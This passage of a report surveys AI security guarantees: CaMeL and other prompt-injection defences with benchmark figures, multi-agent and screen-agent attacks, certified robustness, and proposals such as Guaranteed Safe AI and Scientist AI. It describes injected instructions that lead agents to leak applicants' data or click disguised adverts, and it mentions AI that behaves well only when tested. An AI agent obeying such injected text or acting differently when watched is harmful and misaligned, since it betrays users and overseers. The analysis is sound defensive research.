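Another limitation of CaMeL is that it applies its policies only when the program is about to use a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks on the plan before it runs.

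### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a standard set of 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, combined with attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. These figures, which Narisetty and colleagues quote from the original paper, suggest that the protection has little downside apart from extra computation, since CaMeL processed and produced nearly three times as much text.

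However, AgentDojo is unusually favourable to CaMeL. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts, and they wrote 60 tasks that all do. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, or a website may email it a one-time code. The results below are for agents built on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign (which Nasr and colleagues call MetaSecAlign), which is itself a model. DRIFT and Progent are structural designs that can adjust their restrictions during a task.

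| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, since an agent that did nothing would have scored the same. It scored zero for usefulness partly because the test contains only tasks that a fixed plan handles badly. Real work presumably falls somewhere between the two benchmarks.

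Li and colleagues suggest that training, as in Meta SecAlign, may be the more practical approach. But they tested with a fixed style of attack, and Nasr and colleagues had broken through the same defence 96% of the time with adaptive attacks.

Structural defences have faced fewer adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against attacks that a language model repeatedly revised based only on whether earlier versions had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attack success rate against the PIGuard filter rose from 0% to 28%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller test of Progent on a weak open model. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack tailored to it succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they caution that this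 attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

Ma and colleagues found that the risk depends heavily on how much the user delegates. If the user asks an agent to change an address and gives the new one, outside text determines nothing about the task. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the file determines the amount and payee. If the user asks it to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, whoever can edit the page chooses the actions. Adapted attacks against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open.

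Three structural designs (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, partly by blocking actions that an open-ended request might require. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a user who asks an agent to follow a to-do list wants it to obey outside text, and an item that an attacker has added looks like any other.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less for more capable models, because they can write better plans that account for more of what might happen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carried out together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

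Those tests used CaMeL without security policies, so they measure only the performance lost by planning in advance. Policies can also reduce performance. When Garby and colleagues enabled them for the banking tasks, CaMeL completed half as many.

### Agents that instruct other agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a system of several CaMeL agents can be insecure even if each agent is secure alone. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of some job applications to a colleague called Julie. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent and passes a summary to a messaging agent, which is supposed to send it to Julie.

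An attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treat it as untrusted data. But the coordinator then puts the summary into its request to the messaging agent, and a CaMeL agent treats any request it receives as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

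The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that it can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if the hierarchy includes a tool that returns untrusted text and agents can include what they learn from tools in their requests to each other. This result doesn't contradict CaMeL's original guarantee, which was for a single agent with a trustworthy user. But a company that connected several protected agents could easily assume that the guarantee covered them all.

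Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and never with multi-CaMeL. These were the benchmark's standard attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The researchers warn that this does not show it would resist stronger attacks. Multi-CaMeL also inherits the gap in label tracking that Garby and colleagues found.

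### Agents that use a screen

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking is harder to protect, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with many branches, such as one for handling a cookie notice if it appears. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, versus about five for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, agents built this way kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models.

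An attacker cannot add a branch to the agent's plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click it and open the attacker's website. Because the click was part of the plan, the attack succeeded even though the design worked as intended.

Security policies do little to help here. An interpreter can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen. They expect any defence against this kind of attack to be probabilistic.

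### Which property is guaranteed "by design"

The design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* best supports what security researchers call control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text cannot add an action that the plan did not already contain. This is narrower than the guarantee against prompt injection in general that the title suggests. "By design" is a fair claim for control-flow integrity because the privileged model never receives outside text, so a more persuasive attack does not help. The main conditions are that the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly and no other agent passes on outside text as a request.

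Control-flow integrity does not protect the data an agent uses to carry out its plan. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the plan is to read the bill and send the money. An attacker who has altered the bill cannot make the agent read the user's email, but can change the payee without adding a step to the plan. Stopping that payment requires a policy that treats the payee as untrusted, and perhaps a user who checks the account number before approving.

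CaMeL can therefore keep data from the wrong people only if its policies are good, and because of the known leaks, even good policies may not be enough. Labelling can also fail easily in practice. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed version of FIDES, a related system, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that what an agent tells its user is accurate.

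Li and colleagues concluded in 2026 that nearly all existing defences were still far from ready for real-world use. That seems right for a general assistant that people expect to handle whatever it finds. It is probably too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow, predictable job, such as emailing a daily schedule to a fixed address. For that job, planning in advance has few drawbacks, and the worst an attacker can do is change the text of the email.

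## Mathematical proofs about AI behaviour

CaMeL limits what an attacker can achieve after fooling an AI model, but it guarantees nothing about the model's own answers. Some researchers want to prove mathematically how a model will behave. They have done this for narrow properties of image classifiers, and others have proposed similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world.

### A certificate for one image

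An attacker can usually make a neural network mislabel an image with a change too small for people to see. Randomised smoothing protects against every sufficiently small change, including changes nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee the method allows.

The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, labels them with an ordinary classifier and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against, so a small change to the image has little effect on how many copies get each label.

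Let σ be the strength of the noise. Let p₁ be the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it gives the second most common one. The final label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than the radius R:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

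To prove this, Cohen and colleagues considered the least stable classifier that could produce these votes. After a change of size d, even that classifier would label a share Φ(2.326 − d/0.5) of the noisy copies "cat", where Φ turns a position back into a probability. The share is 63% when d is 1 and 50% when d is 1.16, beyond which "dog" could win. They also proved that the votes alone cannot justify a larger radius.

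The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in it, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. A person would barely notice if all of them were brightened by 0.01, but the size of that change is about 3.9, well outside the radius the certificate covers. The certificate also does not cover rotated or cropped copies of the image.

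The certificate also does not establish that the label is right. If the classifier calls 99% of the noisy copies of a cat "dog", the formula certifies "dog" with the same radius it would give "cat" if 99% were called "cat". *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures an attack's strength by the radius within which the smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the wrong answer. Developers also have to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so they can make an error in the certificate as unlikely as they want but cannot rule it out.

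Cohen and colleagues found that the guarantee reduces accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best noise strength depends on the radius, so accuracy without an attack also varies with the radius.

| Radius | Photographs labelled correctly and certified to this radius | Photographs labelled correctly with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
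| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Rounding errors in verified networks

Other methods analyse the network itself, without adding noise. A "complete" verifier either proves that no change to the input below a given size alters the label or finds one that does. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that such proofs can fail because computers round numbers.

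Verifiers typically treat a neural network's arithmetic as exact, but the software that runs the network rounds its results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which it does its sums. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Rounding errors in a classifier are usually far smaller than this.

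Jia and Rinard tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. For each network, they took 32 images that the verifier had certified and adjusted the brightness until the certificate only just held. They looked for permitted changes that altered the label when the network ran on an actual computer. They tried five common ways of doing the arithmetic and found such changes in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

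This counts as a break because the verifier had certified that no such image existed, and the attacker only had to choose the input. The researchers deliberately used borderline images, so the result does not show how often ordinary images would fail.

Some verifiers already allowed for rounding by calculating upper and lower limits for each result. Jia and Rinard consider this sound, but the limits apply only to a particular way of doing the arithmetic. A company that moves its network to a faster chip could lose the guarantee without changing the network. Jia and Rinard therefore want the developers of these verifiers to specify which implementations their results cover.

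Proving robustness for input changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999 does not reliably protect against numerical error, because the error may exceed that margin. Networks restricted to coarse numerical steps can avoid the problem altogether, though researchers know less about training them.

A more conservative verifier, CROWN, did not certify any of the borderline digits. The researchers made it produce wrong results too by designing the network themselves, as a malicious supplier could.

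### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on the outside world. Such guarantees require defining harm and predicting the future, neither of which is needed to certify that a photograph keeps its label. The approach has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

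For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of traffic and collision rules. The world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and the car's own parts. While the car drives, a monitor would check that conditions still match the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if they don't.

The argument for this approach runs as follows.

1. Testing cannot rule out rare failures, attacks that nobody tried, or a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.
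2. AI systems that could cause catastrophes should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, which require quantitative evidence of safety.
3. A guarantee about consequences needs a model of the world, because the same output can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another.
4. People can build good enough models and specifications, with help from AI.
5. AI can do most of the work of finding proofs, and a simple program can check them.

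The case against relying on tests is strong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The dispute over proofs is mostly about whether good enough models and specifications are possible.

The paper ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from black-box simulators to descriptions that follow provably from the laws of physics. Automated red-teaming, in which software searches for inputs that cause failures, is level 4 on the verifier scale. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet checked.

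### Modelling the physical world

Critics object that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules from which a program could derive guarantees. Even with complete rules, the program would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

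Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that one such proposal for biology would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists still do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), suggested that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physical theories change. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. That seems a good answer to Goertzel, but it does not address the gaps in biological knowledge.

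One of three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, even though the proof is flawless in both cases. This method makes the uncertainty explicit, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use.

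They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate enough models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI that plans an attack needs only one plan that works and can avoid situations it cannot predict. A verifier has to show that no action it permits will lead to unacceptable harm.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is right, and it is a real advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The Tamarin proofs about contact-tracing apps openly assumed that every phone had an accurate clock, and attackers could still falsify the time.

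People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but it could make a useful assistant impossible, since someone could respond dangerously to almost any advice.

### The gap between a specification and what people want

Suppose a family wants a household robot to stop an elderly relative from falling, and the specification limits the probability of a fall. A robot that never lets her out of bed would satisfy this limit. The proof could be valid and the world model accurate, but the family would be horrified. If they added a rule that she must be able to move around, the robot might follow her everywhere and hold her arm.

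Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to optimise it. A simple measure of harm may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system searches for the best way to satisfy it. An AI could instead learn the specification from human choices, but even unlimited data on those choices is usually compatible with several different sets of preferences.

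Proponents of such proofs have some reasonable replies. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region. It can also be easier to specify the whole system than one part of it. For example, engineers can define a collision, although nobody has a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. An open-ended goal gives a system an incentive to push a measure to extremes, and a specification the system can fully satisfy removes that incentive. Once a specification is public, regulators and citizens can challenge it.

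These replies work best for systems with a narrow job. To prove that a general chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm across every part of life and predict what each user will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and note that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what the system should do. The difficulty is therefore not a reason to prefer those approaches, but it does limit what a proof can guarantee.

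### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give a four-step argument that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any task.

1. However intelligent an AI is, it cannot do what is provably impossible or prove a false theorem.
2. People can check proofs that only an AI could find. A checker for one widely used system of mathematical proof takes just 300 lines of code.
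3. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers could therefore refuse to act without a proof that the action follows rules set by people.
4. If a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

The last step relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation the axioms allow. If there is no proof of safety, the axioms allow some situation in which safety fails. For a computer that the axioms describe completely, that situation is a real danger. But any description of the physical world leaves a lot out, so the failure might occur only in a world that fits the description but differs from ours. The proof could then be missing because the description needs more detail, not because the system is unsafe.

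More worryingly, a system can have a valid proof and still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to prevent this with hardware that provably detects tampering, but they list its development as an unsolved problem. They cite protected areas inside existing chips, including Intel's SGX, as steps in this direction. Two of the physical attacks of 2025 defeated SGX on some processors.

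They expect the AI systems people finally deploy to be mostly ordinary code, because neural networks are too messy to verify. A neural network would first learn how to do a task, and other tools would then translate what it had learned into code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, since neural networks are exceptional at learning but have no special advantage at running a finished method. But they concede that an AI able to translate all its own knowledge into code might already have to be an AGI, which would be too late. They propose instead that a separate AI examine the network from outside, which researchers have so far managed only for parts of networks.

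Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He argues that a developer who built verified tools instead of generally capable AI would lose to competitors. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this through regulation, with a global standard requiring powerful chips to run only code that carries a proof. Besides the proofs, such a standard would need the agreement of governments and chipmakers.

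Some researchers have tried to show that guarantees for general AI are impossible in principle. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at once under strict definitions of those terms. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and an AGI as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. An assistant that sometimes declined a question a person could answer would not count as an AGI, but it might still be safe and useful.

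Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, argues that popular summaries exaggerated this result. No single procedure can judge every possible program, but a developer needs a proof only for the program they intend to run, and can design that program to make the proof easier.

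### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also contributed to the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would not need a separate proof for each action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as "trustworthy and safe by design". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a mathematical case for Scientist AI's main component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

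1. AI systems acquire unwanted goals by imitating people and by receiving rewards for the effects of their answers.
2. The Predictor's training data distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
3. Training rewards agreement with the evidence, never the real-world consequences of an answer.
4. Causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and only a tiny share of possible Predictors would make them.
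5. Nothing in the training steers it towards those few.

The safety theorem combines the last two steps:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the maximum factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

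The proof takes only a few lines if one assumes that C exists. Showing that C and R are small is the difficult part, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither is "directly computable in practice". Experiments could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but they could not on their own confirm that it is small.

To show why they expect R to be tiny, they imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

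Bengio and colleagues call the 1% figure illustrative and note that their theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to expect a very small R. A neural network uses the same weights for all its answers, so a single failure to learn that gradual flattery can harm people might cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a thousand had not learned this, R could be one in a thousand. Such a Predictor would count as dangerous under the paper's definition even though it had no hidden goal.

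When the system is in use, separate software called the guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Small increases could still accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds by 1.009, the odds would rise about 7,800-fold, enough to turn a one-in-a-million risk into nearly 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers must separately show that the total risk stays acceptable.

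Someone also has to define the harm. Bengio and colleagues write that finding a definition that withstands optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem", which is the problem of making AI do what people want. They argue that their definition does not have to be perfect, because training does not optimise the Predictor against it.

That reply is fair for a Predictor that only answers questions. But LawZero, Bengio's organisation, also wants to use Scientist AI to block harmful actions by other advanced AI systems. Those systems might search for actions that cause harm but fall outside the definition, which would bring the optimisation pressure back. The paper does not cover prompt injection or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

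Another objection is that a model may contain knowledge that does not appear in its reports. The design requires the Predictor to support its estimates with statements in ordinary language, whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, so a false explanation should be hard to maintain. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal knowledge might never be expressed in words. The theorem also measures danger by what is foreseeable from the training data, so it offers no protection against hazards that the data gives no reason to expect.

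### What the programmes have built

The 2026 Scientist AI paper presents no trained Predictor. Its safety argument depends on separating claims from facts, but the paper lists requirements for this separation without giving a finished method.

Dalrymple pursued his ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in a programme called Safeguarded AI that began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

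In November 2025 ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The programme moved £18 million into tools for modelling systems and checking proofs about them. In May 2026 Ammann, the programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. By then, international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

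Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. There is good precedent for this, since verified software in an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. A firewall is a much smaller goal than a guarantee about a general AI system, but engineers can specify it. In May 2026 Ammann still described the proof tools as something the programme aimed to deliver.

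### What better theorem provers change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered writing verifiable code and proving it correct to be the two hard steps. The best result they cited was an AI that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further computer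 checks that also confirmed the result.

Finding long proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was when these proposals appeared. That should make it easier to verify firewalls, operating systems and the software that controls what an AI agent may do. Proof checkers may also help to train AI to write correct code because, as Dalrymple told ARIA, a proof must cover every case, whereas code can be written just to pass the tests.

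Even a better prover cannot prove a false claim. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, attackers hijacked agents built on every model they tried. The claim that those models never follow injected instructions is therefore false, and developers would have to change the models or the systems around them before anyone could prove it.

The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement that mathematicians had agreed on for more than a century. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, and people have to check that the statement means what they intended. They can do this with confidence for a well-known conjecture, but no comparable statement exists for "this assistant will not harm its users". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also needed no data about the world, while a proof about harm depends on how bodies, markets and other people will respond.

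Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with these problems too, by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. People would still have to decide which outcome they want in each case, and only observation can show whether a world model is accurate. Ammann expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as AI produces more of the proofs. Her programme is therefore also funding ways for people to examine them, such as tools that present edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

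## How to state and scope a guarantee

In most of the eight cases, the designers had published the limit that later caused trouble, but a headline, a tweet or a press statement left it out. The table takes one prominent claim from each case. The failure was in the definition of the property, the scope of the claim, an assumption, the implementation or the specification.

| Case | Claim | Attacker assumed | What gave way | Result |
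|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of patients | The Swiss contact-tracing app "cannot be used to know location, identities, or activities" | None stated | Scope: people who report a positive test lose some protection | Broken, though the white paper's narrower claim largely holds |
| False exposure alerts | "Users cannot fake exposure events" | Any user | Assumption: a phone that receives an identifier is near the phone that made it | Broken |
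| Android system logs | The contact list "doesn't leave your phone unless you choose to share it" | None stated | Implementation: Google's software copied identifiers into a shared log | Broken as an architectural guarantee, though nobody has shown that a record left a phone |
| InstaHide | Disguised images keep the originals private | Someone with every disguised image | Definition of privacy, and the assumption that matching images was hard | Broken |
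| Federated learning | Raw data stays on the device | A server that is not actively malicious | Scope: updates can reveal the data | Literally true of the original systems, but narrower than advertised |
| Cloud AI on confidential hardware | "No one — including Meta and WhatsApp — can access" the messages | Insiders, suppliers and other users | Assumption: nobody physically tampers with the processors | Narrower than advertised, with no public attack on the service itself |
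| CaMeL | It defeats prompt injections "by design" | The author of text that the agent reads | Scope: the text cannot add an action but can change its details | Narrower than advertised |
| Mathematical proofs | No small change to a certified image alters its label | Someone who chooses the input | Assumption of exact arithmetic; specification, in proposals about the physical world | Broken for some images; nobody has built the wider systems |

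### Where the cases differ

Each result depends on which sentence counts as the claim. The claim about faked exposure events comes from the DP-3T white paper, where Troncoso and colleagues list the properties that a tracing app must provide. Their changelog entry for 7 April 2020 mentions a replay attack that creates fake contacts in the low-cost design. They knew that this design did not fully meet the requirement, but someone who read only that list would not have known.

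The remedy depends on which part of the guarantee failed. Google could fix the Android log with a software update. But when the scope is wrong, the software already works as intended, so the developer has to change either the claim or the design. A failed assumption is harder to notice because the software may not have changed, as when researchers found ways to attack processors that were already in data centres. Without an agreed definition of the guaranteed property, nobody can tell whether a repair has worked.

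In federated learning and cloud AI, the company making the guarantee is also one of the attackers that users worry about. The company writes the threat model, and may count individual employees as attackers but leave out the company as a whole. In CaMeL, the attacker is an outsider, and the developer wants to stop the attack as much as the user does.

A broken claim is not necessarily more harmful than one that is true but narrow. Nobody has identified a victim of the Android flaw, whereas researchers recovered whole photographs even though the promise about raw data remained true.

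### What a defensible statement contains

A defensible guarantee describes the property in testable terms. InstaHide did not do this for privacy as a whole, so people could still argue about whether the attack counted. Its narrower conjecture about matching disguised images was testable, and the attack settled it.

A well-stated guarantee also identifies who is protected. The contact-tracing apps gave less protection to people who reported a positive test, who had the most to keep private. A promise to WhatsApp "users" leaves unclear whether it covers group members who never turned on the AI service.

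A guarantee needs to state the attacker's powers just as precisely. The secure aggregation guarantee excluded actively malicious servers, so later demonstrations of what such a server could do did not refute it. A company that promises only that "the server cannot see your data" cannot make the same defence, because users may reasonably take the promise to cover malicious servers too.

A guarantee should identify who is responsible for each of its assumptions. DP-3T's assumption about Bluetooth addresses depended on Google, Apple and the phone manufacturers, not on the app's developers. In cloud AI, the chipmakers exclude physical attacks, so no one takes responsibility for them unless Meta does.

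Exclusions belong beside the claim they limit. Near the front, the DP-3T white paper lists enforcing quarantine and locating hotspots as non-goals. Users probably cared more that their contacts might learn of their diagnosis, but the white paper covers this only in the privacy analysis, more than 15 pages later.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) recommends that developers record what their tests of an AI system did not cover. In its example, a warehouse robot handles a load on a guarded test stand, and the record lists contact with people as a remaining risk. The paper also argues that a claim about a system in use can be no stronger than its weakest necessary piece of evidence. By that rule, Meta's two software audits cannot make up for the lack of any physical test of its processors.

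If a guarantee has a meaningful number, the statement should give it and explain what it measures. Without the number, Google could truthfully describe its strongest and weakest differentially private Gboard models in the same words. Without the explanation, VaultGemma's ε means little to a reader who does not know that it covers one sequence of text rather than one person. Some guarantees have no usable number, and making one up would be worse than giving none. For example, nobody can calculate the bound in the safety theorem for Scientist AI.

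Systems change, so a guarantee needs to state its date and the version of the system it covers. Troncoso and colleagues warned that their security and privacy analyses would no longer hold if extra data were shared with researchers. Apple's promise for Private Cloud Compute has stayed the same while the service has moved partly onto other companies' hardware. Even a mathematical proof about a neural network may not hold on a different chip.

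The last item is a finding that would prove the statement false. Backpropagation clipping was published with a specific ε, so Tramèr's team knew what would disprove the claim, and the developers accepted the team's result. Naming such a finding in advance also makes it harder for a developer to weaken the claim after an attack, as Carlini accused InstaHide's designers of doing.

### "100% private & secure", rewritten

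Governor Newsom used these words about California's contact-tracing app. For a similar app on the Google-Apple system, a health department could write:

> If you never report a positive test, nobody who records this app's Bluetooth signals can use them to follow you for more than about 15 minutes. If you report one, your phone publishes up to 14 daily keys, each of which links about 96 numbers that your phone broadcast that day. People who were near you may then be able to work out that you tested positive, and someone with several Bluetooth receivers could trace where you went. The app can also give false warnings, because someone may forward a signal from elsewhere, and we cannot prevent this. This statement covers version 2.1 of the app on phones with the June 2021 updates to Google's or Apple's exposure notification software. The protection for people who have not reported a test holds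 against other users, anyone with Bluetooth receivers and our own staff, even if they break the rules. It does not hold against someone who takes or hacks your phone, or against Apple, Google or your phone's manufacturer, who control the phone's software. Your phone must change its Bluetooth address whenever it changes the number it broadcasts, and must keep these numbers hidden from other apps. Apple, Google and your phone's manufacturer are responsible for both conditions, and we publish a list of phones that fail either one. We are responsible for giving upload codes only to people who have tested positive. This statement is wrong if a phone fails either condition and is not on our list, or if anyone, using only Bluetooth recordings and published keys, links two numbers from different periods that came from the phone of someone who has not reported a test.

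Without the list of phones, the department would be making a promise that did not hold on some people's phones. Many devices used fixed Bluetooth addresses, and before Google's fix the list would have had to include Android phones whose preinstalled apps could read the log. Compiling the list is a burden, because the department would have had to test phones as well as its own app.

### "Immune to prompt injection", rewritten

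Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that handles email and bills, and advertises it as "immune to prompt injection". If the assistant relies on its model to recognise attacks, the company has only test results and no guarantee that it could restate. Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to secure AI agents completely. He describes current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do.

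If the assistant instead plans its actions before it reads any outside text, as CaMeL does, the company has more to offer. It could write the following, in which the test figures are invented:

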